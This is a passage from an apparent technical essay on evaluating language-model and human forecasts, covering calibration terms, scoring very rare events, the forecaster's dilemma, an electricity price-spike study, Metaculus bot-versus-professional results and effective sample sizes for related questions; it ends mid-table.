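Other studies from 2026 found models with much worse calibration. *CHAIN* (2026) compares plain prompting with a method that links evidence by cause and time, using three language models and eight datasets. With plain prompting, the reliability term averaged 0.045 and the resolution term 0.028, so the models scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate even though they had some ability to tell cases apart. The new method reduced the reliability term to 0.014 and raised the resolution term to 0.047. Recalibration alone could have reduced the reliability term, but raising the resolution term required better use of the evidence.

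*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) shows how much recalibration can improve forecasts. Four models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the base rate. The researchers applied Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve that converts a model's stated probabilities into better calibrated ones. This improved DeepSeek's score to 0.148, so its extreme answers had helped distinguish the trials that would be completed from those that wouldn't.

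All four models were too pessimistic, Claude most of all. Its forecasts averaged 66%, while 75% of the trials were completed. Ranking the models by average bias would have put Claude last, yet after calibration it had the best Brier score of the four, 0.091. In six repeated runs on 150 of the trials, its AUC was never below 0.928, while DeepSeek's never exceeded 0.798. Some of this apparent ability may be memory, since the models could have learned about some of the trials in training.

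DeepSeek was also inconsistent between runs. For 21% of the 150 trials, its answer jumped between 0% and 100%. Murphy's split has no separate term for this noise, which lowers the resolution term and raises the reliability term. The reliability term rises because the highest forecasts are partly high by chance, so the events happen less often than those forecasts imply.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses a different split, into systematic bias, useful information and noise. The researchers trained versions of one model with different scoring rules as the reward. Training on the log score reduced noise the most, while training on the Brier score was among the best for adding information. Versions that improved by similar amounts overall could therefore have different strengths. These estimates rest on a statistical model of how forecasts arise. The parts add up to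 the improvement predicted by that model, which differed from the observed improvement by one or two percentage points of the original score.

Separating the terms also helps explain why combining forecasts works. Peng and colleagues used ForecastBench questions to compare 70 model configurations in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared sub-questions. In 11 groups, a weighted combination of two weaker models did at least as well as the strongest single model. The researchers found that recalibrating the models individually, which would also tone down overconfident forecasts, couldn't generally explain the gains. The combinations probably told cases apart better, as one would expect if the two models' forecasts reflected different information. But each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the best pair may have led partly by luck.

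Ding and colleagues found that their four models made similar predictions for the 2026 World Cup and failed to beat the betting market, but differed sharply in calibration. This could plausibly happen if the models were trained on much the same material but express confidence differently. But 104 matches is a small sample, so the differences in calibration need consistency bars before anyone uses them to choose a model.

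## Scoring events that almost never happen

Some of the questions people most want answered are about very unlikely events, such as a war between two particular countries or the collapse of a large bank. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them will happen. In that case, the forecaster would score slightly worse than someone who had given every event a 0% chance.

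An evaluator needs about 300 cases without a single event to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, because at a rate of exactly 1%, there would still be no events in 300 cases about 5% of the time. If one event does happen, the evaluator needs about 470 cases in total to reach the same conclusion.

What an evaluator can learn depends much more on the number of events than on the number of questions. With ten events, the true rate is uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction, whether there were 1,000 questions or 100,000.

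### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose one forecaster gives every event in a long series a 1% chance, another gives every event a 0.1% chance, and the 1% forecaster is right. The table shows how far that forecaster is ahead (+) or behind (−) on a question.

| | Event happens | No event | Average if 1% is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | +0.0179 | −0.000099 | +0.000081 |
| Log score | +2.30 | −0.0090 | +0.0141 |

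The better forecaster does slightly worse on 99 questions out of 100 and makes up the whole loss on the other one. One event offsets about 181 questions where the event doesn't happen on the Brier score, and about 254 on the log score. The 1% forecaster therefore wins on the Brier score if more than 0.55% of the events happen, and on the log score if more than 0.39% do.

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that in a comparison like this, the number of events is the only feature of the outcomes that affects the difference in scores. A test on either score is therefore a test of whether the event rate is above that score's break-even rate. The true rate of 1% is 0.45 percentage points above the break-even rate for the Brier score and 0.61 above the one for the log score, and the number of questions needed is inversely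 proportional to the square of this gap. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, a test on Brier scores needs about 3,800 independent questions, of which about 38 would be events, and a test on log scores needs about 2,100, of which about 21 would be events.

The Brier score is sometimes more efficient than the log score. If the true rate were 0.1%, the Brier score's break-even rate would be further from it than the log score's, and the Brier score would need fewer questions.

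An evaluator who only wants to know whether 0.1% is too low needs far less data. Among 300 questions, two or more events would happen about 80% of the time if the true rate is 1%, but only 4% of the time if it is 0.1%. Two events in 300 are good evidence against the forecast of 0.1%, but they don't establish that 1% is closer to the truth, so the tests on scores need more questions.

Earthquake researchers deal with even lower rates. In one of Serafini and colleagues' examples, one forecaster gives each of 10,000 map cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and another gives each cell a third of that chance. An evaluator needs earthquakes in more than 12 cells to prefer the higher forecast with 95% confidence, but that forecast implies only ten on average. If the higher forecast is exactly right, more than 12 cells will have an earthquake about one time in five.

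### When 0% beats 2%

The Brier score and the log score are both proper, but they rank wrong forecasts differently. *The problem with the Brier score* objects that a forecast of zero can get a better Brier score than a reasonable small probability. If the true chance is 1%, for example, forecasting 0% adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score compared with forecasting 1%, while forecasting 2.1% adds 0.00012, so 0% gets the better score. Under the log score, a 0% forecast receives an infinite penalty if the event happens even once. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) considers the log score better suited to rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities.

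The right score depends on how people will use the forecast. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. They also warn against the parimutuel gambling score, which earthquake researchers have used to rank forecasts. It treats forecasters as gamblers who share a pot, so each forecaster's score depends on the others' forecasts. If the true chance of an event is 0.1% and an opponent says 0.4%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected gambling score than a forecast of 0.1%.

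Low probabilities also cause trouble for systems that run a model many times and report the share of runs in which the event happens. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, gives the example of 50 runs and an event with a 1% chance. Even if each run correctly has a 1% chance of producing the event, the reported share is usually 0% or 2%. This noise adds 0.0002 to the expected Brier score, while using a model that never produces the event adds only 0.0001, so the score favours that model.

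Ferro corrects the Brier score by subtracting *z*(1 − *z*)/(*m* − 1), where *z* is the reported share and *m* is the number of runs. The result estimates how the model would score with unlimited runs. This is the right score for choosing between models, but someone who has to act on the reported share needs the uncorrected score.

### What an average over mixed questions hides

Most benchmarks mix rare events with much more uncertain ones, which then mostly determine the average score. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 questions that have a base rate of 5% and 50 that are coin flips. One forecaster has perfect foresight on the rare events and says 50% on the coin flips. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves the Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, and so gets the better average score.

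| | Rare events | Coin flips | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 |

The second forecaster gets a much better Brier score, although the first foresaw every disaster. Forecasting only the base rate of a rare event already gives a Brier score close to zero, so a better forecast can improve it only slightly. The gap is much smaller under the log score. If the second forecaster improves on the coin flips by correctly giving 82% or 18%, the average log penalties are 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second.

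One ForecastBench question template asks whether a country will have more than ten times as many events of a given type, such as riots, over the next 30 days as its recent monthly average plus one. The answer is presumably almost always "no", so these questions improve every forecaster's average Brier score and hardly affect the ranking.

A separate skill score for the rare events would give the first forecaster 1 and the second 0. But a test of 50 questions with a base rate of 5% contains two or three events on average, and 8% of such tests contain none, so even this comparison could depend heavily on luck.

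### Wrongly resolved questions

Because the log score is sensitive to small probabilities, a single event or resolution error can also change the average substantially. A forecaster who gave an event a 0.01% chance loses 9.2 points if it happens. Over 1,000 questions, that loss lowers the average by 0.0092, about two-thirds of the expected difference between the 1% and 0.1% forecasters. The forecaster loses the same points if the event didn't happen but the organisers mistakenly recorded that it did.

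Such mistakes are fairly common. Paleka and colleagues write that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. They also cite an error rate of 1–5% in an earlier project that used an AI search tool to resolve machine-written questions.

They prove that errors in recording outcomes can reward dishonest forecasts under the log score. In their model, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the organisers record the wrong answer on a share *η* of the questions. A forecaster can then improve its expected score by never going below 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*) or above 1 minus that amount. With an error rate of 2%, the lower limit is 3.8%. The expected score improves by 2*η* − ln(1 + 2*η*), which is only 0.0008 at that error rate, so a forecaster gains little from dishonesty on a test like this one.

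Errors in recording outcomes distort scores much more when nearly all the questions are about rare events. Suppose each event has a true chance of 0.1% and the organisers record 1% of the outcomes wrongly. About 1.1% of the questions then resolve "yes", and 91% of those are mistakes. A forecaster who says 1% will beat one who correctly says 0.1%, on both the Brier score and the log score. Even an error rate of 0.5% would reverse the ranking.

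The best remedy is probably for a person to check every "yes" outcome that forecasters thought very unlikely, since there will be few of them. Wrong "no" answers matter less, because an error rate of 1% would hide only one real event in a hundred. Organisers can also announce a floor before the test, such as 0.1%, and raise all lower forecasts to it. Forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% then score the same, but hardly any test has enough events to distinguish them anyway.

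### Scores for yes-or-no warnings

Meteorologists have developed special measures for warnings of rare events, such as Finley's tornado forecasts. These measures start from the hit rate *H*, the share of events that had a warning, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of non-events that had one. In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson (2011) examine 6,266 rain forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, both rates fell towards zero. Most common measures also approach an uninformative value as events get rarer, however good the forecasts are.

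The extreme dependency score, which Stephenson and others proposed in 2008, measures how quickly the hits disappear. With *p* as the base rate, it is

(ln *p* − ln *H*)/(ln *p* + ln *H*).

Suppose a forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events, and the events become ten times rarer. Hits also become ten times rarer if the forecaster is perfect, but a hundred times rarer if the warnings are issued at random. The score is 1 for the perfect forecaster and 0 for the random one. Forecasts of heavy rain at Eskdalemuir scored about two-thirds, which means that their hits would become about 16 times rarer.

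Anyone can get a perfect score by always issuing a warning, because the hit rate, *H*, is then 1. The score also changes with the base rate, even if the forecaster's skill does not. In an artificial example with a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the score is 0.59 when 10% of cases are events and 0.34 when 30% are. A later version, the symmetric extreme dependency score, is harder to exploit but still depends on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson therefore propose the extremal dependence index, which replaces the base rate, *p*, in the formula with the false-alarm rate, *F*, and a symmetric version with additional terms. In the same example, the two indices are 0.67 and 0.71 at both base rates.

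Finley's table gives an extremal dependence index of 0.72, so by this measure the forecasts were much better than chance. Ferro and Stephenson recommend first adjusting the threshold for a warning until there are as many warnings as events, but Finley issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes. The extreme dependency score is 0.74, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.1. The margin depends on the number of tornadoes and would be about 0.3 with five instead of 51.

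Meteorologists still use these indices. *FuXi-Extreme* (2023) used the symmetric index to test an AI weather model's forecasts of extremes. In *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026) found that the simpler index gives consistent results for both rare and frequent winds.

These indices are much less useful for probabilities of one-off events, because an evaluator would have to turn each probability into a "yes" or "no", which discards most of the information in the forecast. They are also most informative when events get steadily rarer along a scale, such as millimetres of rain, and a question about a coup has no such scale. Ferro recommends an ordinary proper score, such as the Brier score, for probabilities that an extreme event will happen. An evaluator who wants a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the base rate can use the AUC, which needs no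 warning threshold.

When an event is defined by a quantity passing a threshold, it may be better to ask for a forecast of the quantity's whole distribution. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, trained models to forecast strong wind and heavy rain in south-eastern France. Some models learned only from whether each observation had exceeded a threshold, while others learned the whole distribution of wind speeds or rainfall and derived the probability from that. The advantage of the second approach grew as exceedances became rarer, because those models could learn from the value of every observation, including near misses.

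The same idea could help with questions about casualties or inflation, and FutureEval already collects distributions on numeric questions. It would help less where extreme cases have different causes from ordinary ones. For example, years of data on border skirmishes may be of little use for estimating the chance of a full-scale war.

### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. According to Serafini and colleagues, the estimated chance of a strong earthquake in the area was around 0.1% in the days before it struck. That estimate may have been reasonable.

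Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use this case to introduce a general problem. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. On yes/no questions, this follows directly from the Brier score. When the answer is "yes", a forecast of probability *f* scores (1 − *f*)², so a forecast of 100% gets the best score.

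Lerch and colleagues show that the problem also affects forecasts of quantities. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance of the predictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part, another always forecast the long-run average, and a third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
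|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. Lerch and colleagues got the same result when the simulated forecasters gave full probability distributions and were scored with the log score. The problem goes away if outcomes are highly predictable, which rare political and economic events usually aren't.

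Giving extra weight to the events that happened is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose an evaluator counts every "yes" ten times because missing a disaster is worse than a false alarm. A forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance then gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.99), or about 9%.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that even grouping the results by outcome and looking at each group separately biases the evaluation. It is safe to group them by forecast, as in a reliability diagram, or by anything people knew beforehand, such as whether a question was about war. An evaluator who cares most about wars can therefore give more weight to all questions about war, including the many that resolve "no".

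This warning applies to language models too. After a surprising event, someone will look for the model that gave it the highest probability, and that model may give high probabilities to everything. Scoring long-range questions before their deadlines also favors such models.

For forecasts of quantities, Lerch and colleagues recommend proper scores that emphasise extremes. One of them adds up the Brier scores for the forecast's implied probabilities of exceeding each threshold above a chosen level. It uses every case, including those in which nothing extreme happened, and in the simulation it again ranked the extremist last. But such scores don't add evidence. In several simulated comparisons, tests with the ordinary log score detected the better forecaster at least as often as tests with the weighted scores.

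### Electricity price spikes

Spikes in electricity prices are rare but recur often enough to study. In Australia's main electricity market, the price in each of five regions changes every five minutes and sometimes jumps to many times its normal level. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a language model could improve forecasts of these spikes by reading the market operator's notices about outages, reserve shortages and similar problems.

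The language model reads each notice once and fills in eight fields, such as the type of event, the regions affected and the start time. A conventional statistical model, not the language model, produces the probabilities. It combines these fields with 34 numeric inputs, including the operator's own price forecasts, and gives the probability that a spike will begin within the next 60 minutes or 24 hours. A spike begins when the price rises above 600 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour after three intervals at or below that level.

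Lin and colleagues compared this system with three others. One used only the numbers. Another extracted information from the notices with fixed rules instead of a language model. The third was a control with the same extra fitting step but no text, because refitting a model can improve its calibration even if the new information is useless.

The first test was a backtest covering July 2022 to July 2024, with about 365,000 forecasts for each horizon and 967 spikes. At 60 minutes, adding the language model's information made the Brier score 0.66% worse than using the numbers alone (95% interval 0.24% to 1.04% worse). At 24 hours, it improved the score by 1.65% compared with the control (0.54% to 2.74%), but the fixed rules improved it by 1.47%. The backtest had enough spikes to detect small differences, but it showed no sign that the language model got more useful information from the notices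 than the fixed rules did.

For the final test, the researchers fixed three hypotheses and then scored forecasts for 15 August to 17 October 2026, a period whose prices they had not looked at.

| Hypothesis | Horizon | Improvement in Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's information beats numbers alone | 60 minutes | −0.09% | Not established |
| It beats the fixed rules | 60 minutes | | Not tested, because the first hypothesis failed |
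| It beats the control without text | 24 hours | +0.37% (−9.74% to +1.39%) | Not established |

By then, the first hypothesis left little to test, because the text could barely change the forecasts in the final 60-minute system. The researchers added the third hypothesis after the backtest had turned out favourably. They also kept the fixed plan on their own computers instead of in a public registry, so readers have to trust their account of the timing. But they disclose all this, and since the results were negative, there is little reason to suspect that they adjusted the plan to get them.

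The main problem was that the final test had only five spikes, on three days, though it had 30,720 forecasts for each horizon. The system made a forecast every 15 minutes, so each spike counted as a "yes" for 96 of the 24-hour forecasts. The five spikes therefore produced 480 "yes" answers, which came from only two of the 22 three-day blocks that the researchers used to calculate the uncertainty.

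Before the test, the researchers estimated only about a 27% chance of confirming the third hypothesis, and that estimate assumed many more spikes than occurred. The share of 24-hour forecasts followed by a spike fell from 14.0% in the backtest to 1.56% in the test. As a result, every system's 24-hour forecasts, including those derived from the operator's, did worse than a constant forecast of 1.56%, although nobody could have known that figure in advance.

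During one of the five spikes, the price reached $23,200. Throughout the hour before it, the systems with and without the language model both put the chance of a spike at 0.9% or less. This alone doesn't show that either system failed, because it counts only a spike that happened and leaves out the times when none did.

At the backtest's average rate, the final test would have contained about 80 spikes. The researchers had a deadline, so they fixed the test's dates and had to accept however many spikes occurred. A test of rare events can instead run until a set number of separate events have occurred, but its end date is then unpredictable.

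## Counting how much independent evidence there is

The electricity test had 30,720 forecasts but only five spikes, so the number of forecasts greatly overstated the amount of evidence. Tests of ordinary questions have a milder version of this problem, because many of their questions depend on the same events. To tell whether one forecaster is better than another, an evaluator has to work out how much luck could have changed the difference between their scores. This calculation is easiest when the questions are unrelated.

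### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

If two forecasters answer the same questions, an evaluator can subtract one's score from the other's on each question. These paired differences usually vary less than the scores, because a surprising outcome tends to worsen both scores. If there are *n* independent questions and the paired differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the average difference has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the average. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

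The same quantities determine how many questions a test needs. To be significant, the observed gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, bad luck would push the observed gap below the limit half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the true gap equal to 2.8 × *s*/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

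*n* = (2.8 × *s* / true gap)².

Detecting half the gap therefore takes four times as many questions.

For example, suppose every event has a 30% chance, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 20%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.01. The first forecaster scores 0.15 better when an event happens and 0.05 worse when it doesn't, so the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.092, and the test needs about 660 questions. If the forecasters answered separate sets of questions, the random variation in outcomes would not cancel when their scores were compared, and each would need about 8,600 questions.

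The second forecaster can also be a constant forecast of the base rate. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, derived formulas for the sampling error of the Brier score and the skill score. They found that when events are infrequent, it takes a few hundred forecasts to establish any skill. A simple case gives a similar answer. Suppose 10% of events happen, and a forecaster correctly gives a 5% chance to four-fifths of them and 30% to the rest. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.080, against 0.090 for the base rate. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.086, so the test needs about 570 questions. (For much rarer events, it can need thousands.)

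Testing many pairs of forecasters requires even more questions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organising forecasting work among copies of Claude Opus 4.6, using 100 Polymarket questions. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten possible pairs would need a *p*-value below 0.005. That raises the 2.8 in the formula to about 3.65, which means 70% more questions are needed. No difference between set-ups remained significant after the correction, and with 100 questions only a very large difference could have.

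### Six seasons of bots against professionals

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments provide the longest series of live comparisons between AI systems and professional forecasters. Each season, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals and does the same for the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't get into the team through luck on the comparison questions. On each shared question, the bots' score is

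100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome. A score of −5 means, for example, that the bots gave it 57% and the professionals 60%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
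| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The spring result comes from 99 questions. Its interval implies a standard error of 1.8 points and a standard deviation of 18.2. If the true gap is 1.25 points, confirming it would take (2.8 × 18.2/1.25)², or about 1,700 independent questions. At a hundred questions a season and three seasons a year, Metaculus would need almost six years, and the bots would have changed completely by then. A single season of this size can reliably detect only a gap of about 5 points or more.

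As Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, points out, the lack of a significant difference doesn't make the result a tie. To show that two forecasters are about equally good, an evaluator should decide beforehand how small a gap is too small to matter, and then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. The spring interval lies within 5 points of zero, so it is decent evidence of near-parity for anyone who considers 5 points small. With a margin of 2 points, the test would need about 700 questions even if the teams were exactly equal. (The Forecasting Research Institute's claim of parity on ForecastBench also relies on a difference that isn't significant.)

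The professionals had the better score on 64% of the spring questions. If each team were equally likely to win a question, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. But the share of questions won is not a proper score, so this doesn't prove that the professionals were better. If every event has a 70% chance, someone who always says 80% beats someone who always says 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, but has a worse average score. The bots won less often in the spring, but many of their wins were larger.

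Dividing the questions by type leaves even less evidence about each type. The bots were 2.5 points behind on the 63 yes/no questions and 3.5 points ahead on numeric ones. If the differences vary as much within each type as they do overall, both figures are about one standard error from zero.

The first four seasons show no clear trend, since a constant score of −15 lies inside all four intervals. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, however, the score improved by 18.8 points, which is four times the improvement's standard error of about 4.7. Luck is very unlikely to explain this, but the questions changed as well as the bots. The standard deviation of the paired differences also fell from about 42 to 18, which suggests that the two teams' forecasts had become more alike. With the smaller standard deviation, detecting a given gap takes about a fifth as many questions.

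In the summer season, the bots trailed by 0.26 points, with a *p*-value of 0.935. Wilson reports no significant change since the spring (*p* = 0.784). The summer *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3.2, which I used to calculate the last interval in the table. So although the summer estimate is closer to zero than the spring one, it is weaker evidence of parity. Averaging the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. The bots have closed most of the gap since mid-2025, but it is unclear which team is ahead.

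The professionals look better in individual rankings. In the spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in the summer four did. Combining bots improves their scores, up to a point. In the spring, the best bot scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

### What a group of related questions is worth

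These standard errors assume that the questions are independent. If some share a cause, the true standard error is usually larger. Suppose a test has *n* questions in groups of *m*, and any two paired differences in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, while those in different groups are unrelated. The variance of a group's total is then

*m s*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρ s*² = *m s*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

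Adding up the *n*/*m* groups and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average difference, *s*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. With independent questions it would be *s*²/*n*. The test is therefore worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. This number is the effective sample size.

With 500 questions in groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 5.8 and the effective sample size is about 86. An evaluator who ignored the groups would report an interval 2.4 times too narrow. If the two forecasters were equally good, the evaluator would find a statistically significant difference 42% of the time instead of 5%.

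Writing more questions about the same events adds little independent evidence. With a correlation of 0.2, a group can never provide more evidence than 1/0.2, or five, independent questions, however large it is. Doubling the size of each of the 20 groups raises the effective sample size only from 86 to 93, whereas doubling the number of groups raises it to 172. The same limit applies to ForecastBench's dataset questions, each of which can cover up to eight dates. If the paired differences for the eight dates had a correlation of 0.5, the eight together would provide less evidence than two independent questions.

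Weak correlations matter too if they affect the whole test. If every pair among 500 questions had a correlation of just 0.02, the effective sample size would be about 46. Nobody could spot such a small correlation by looking at a few pairs of questions. Paleka and colleagues write that the Covid-19 pandemic probably affected almost every question of practical importance, so a test run only in early 2020 would have had this problem.

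### Why related outcomes are a poor guide

The formula uses the correlation between paired differences, which may differ from the correlation between outcomes. Suppose a recession would make "yes" more likely on 20 economic questions. If one forecaster gives higher probabilities than the other on all 20, a recession helps that forecaster on every question. If the forecaster is higher on ten and lower on ten by similar amounts, the gains and losses roughly cancel, and the average difference depends less on luck than it would with 20 unrelated questions. Questions on which the forecasters agree barely matter, since their paired differences are close to zero.

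Score differences can also be related when the outcomes are unrelated. If a model misunderstands how a database counts riots, it will do badly on every riot question from that database, even though riots in Peru have nothing to do with riots in Kenya. Those questions provide good evidence that the model is bad at forecasting riots, but much weaker evidence about how well it forecasts in general.

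Meteorologists have studied these effects mostly in daily forecasts, because wet days tend to follow wet days. In 2010 Daniel Wilks examined how this affects the Brier score and the skill score. When weather persists, an accurate forecaster issues similar forecasts on consecutive days, so the daily scores are correlated too. Intervals that ignore this correlation are too narrow, and *p*-values are too small. Wilks found that the problem gets worse as forecasts become more accurate and events become rarer. It affects the skill score less than the Brier score, probably because the reference forecast is scored on the same run of weather and some of the luck cancels. He also derived corrections to the sample size.

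A simpler correction works for the average of a series in which neighboring values have a correlation of *r* and the correlation is multiplied by *r* for each further step between values. The effective sample size is about *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *n* is the number of values. If a year of daily paired differences has a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, the 365 days provide about as much information as 122 independent days.

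*Quantifying the predictability of a predictand* (Jarman and Smith, 2018) shows that evaluators have to measure the correlation in the scores, because the correlation in the weather can be misleading. In one of its simulated series, each value equals 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. A forecaster who knows this rule is wrong only about the new noise, so the scores are independent and a thousand forecasts count as a thousand. Someone who always forecasts the long-run distribution gets scores with a correlation of 0.81 from one step to the next, so by the formula above, a thousand of these forecasts count as about 105 independent ones. Comparing a good forecaster with the base rate can therefore introduce correlation that the good forecaster's own scores don't have.

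In another of their simulations, consecutive values are uncorrelated, but the scores have a correlation of 0.52. The series is chaotic, and the quality of the forecast depends on the series' current state. An evaluator who checked only the outcomes for correlation would miss the correlation in the scores.

Jarman and Smith propose an easy check that needs no formula:

1. Shuffle the scores into a random order, which destroys any dependence.
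2. Split both the original and the shuffled series into blocks of equal length, and average the scores in each block.
3. Compare how much the block averages vary. If they vary more in the original series, the scores are dependent.
4. Repeat with longer blocks, if there are enough data, until the two series agree.

In a simulated chaotic system, averages of 32 consecutive scores varied about as much as averages of 16 independent ones, so the effective sample size was half the actual one. A worse forecasting system showed no such effect on the same data, which fits Wilks's finding about accuracy. The check also works for groups of related questions, if the evaluator shuffles questions between groups and compares how much the group averages vary before and after. For example, if the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages over 25 independent questions should have a standard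 deviation of 0.04. If the standard deviation of the real group averages is 0.096, their variance is 5.8 times the variance expected under independence, and the evaluator can divide the number of questions by 5.8 to get the effective sample size.

Economists have the same problem with quarterly surveys. Lahiri and Yang (2016), in *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, derived standard errors that allow for this correlation. They applied these to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey about the American economy, and found that the conventional formulas did not account for all the variability.

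### Grouping, resampling and weighting

Most tests of language models consist of different questions asked at about the same time, so the evaluator has to decide which ones to treat as related. One possible rule groups all questions that depend on the same election, company or data series, and all questions about one country's economy in the same quarter. The evaluator should fix the groups before any outcomes are known, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons for whichever grouping makes the result significant. When it is unclear whether questions are related, the evaluator should group them, because splitting related questions makes the interval too narrow.

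The evaluator can then estimate the standard error by resampling, as Dominus did for the ForecastBench entries, but with whole groups instead of single questions. This method is called the cluster bootstrap. For a test with 40 groups, a computer draws 40 groups at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the average paired difference. It does this several thousand times, and the standard deviation of those averages is the estimated standard error. Since related questions always stay together, the evaluator doesn't need to know their correlation.

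For forecasts that repeat every day or hour, blocks of time take the place of groups. Each block must be longer than the dependence lasts, but longer blocks mean fewer blocks. Even the number of blocks can overstate the evidence. In the electricity test, two of the 22 blocks contained every "yes" outcome.

Resampling works badly with few groups, and Jarman and Smith warn that very small samples are always a challenge for it. If there are five equally large groups and their averages follow a normal distribution, a standard 95% interval from resampling contains the true gap only about 85% of the time. With 20 groups, the figure is about 93%. Using Student's *t* distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard error itself, corrects the shortfall, but with five groups the interval then extends 2.8 standard errors in each direction instead of two.

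Another option is to flip the sign of each group's average difference at random and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one. This test makes fewer assumptions, but it can't produce a significant result at the 5% level with only five groups. Five groups allow 32 combinations of signs, so even if one forecaster wins in all five, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/32, or about 6%.

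An evaluator can also give related questions less weight. For example, a test might have 100 unrelated questions and one group of 25 that have a correlation of 0.2.

| Method | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Count all 125 questions equally | 64 |
| Leave out the group | 100 |
| Weight each question in the group by 1/25 | 102 |
| Weight each question in the group by 1/5.8 | 104 |

If all questions count equally, the extra 25 make the test much worse, because luck on a single event can move a fifth of the total. The best weight for a question in a group of *m* is 1/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), but the exact weight isn't very important, because most of the benefit comes from not letting the group dominate the total.

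Metaculus gives lower weights to some of the related questions in its bot tournament. When it recalculated the spring ranking without the weights, the top ten bots were the same, but the eighth and tenth swapped places. The questions used to compare bots with professionals all have full weight. Metaculus draws them at random from each week's questions, which should limit the number about any one event, but some are probably still related. If they came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the 99 questions would provide as much evidence as 55 independent questions, and the spring interval would widen to about −6.1 to 3.6.

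Weighting the questions doesn't add independent evidence either. In a test with only five groups, it keeps the largest group from deciding the result, but five groups are too few to estimate accurately the correlation that determines the best weights. The standard error still has to be computed from whole groups, because questions in the same group remain correlated after they are down-weighted.

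### Betting on a shared outcome

Related questions also reward gambling. Suppose all 100 questions on a test resolve "yes" if one party wins the next election and "no" if it loses, and the party has a 50% chance of winning. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler guesses that the party will win and gives every question a higher probability.

| Forecast on all 100 questions | Brier score if the party wins | Brier score if it loses | Expected score |
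|---|---|---|---|
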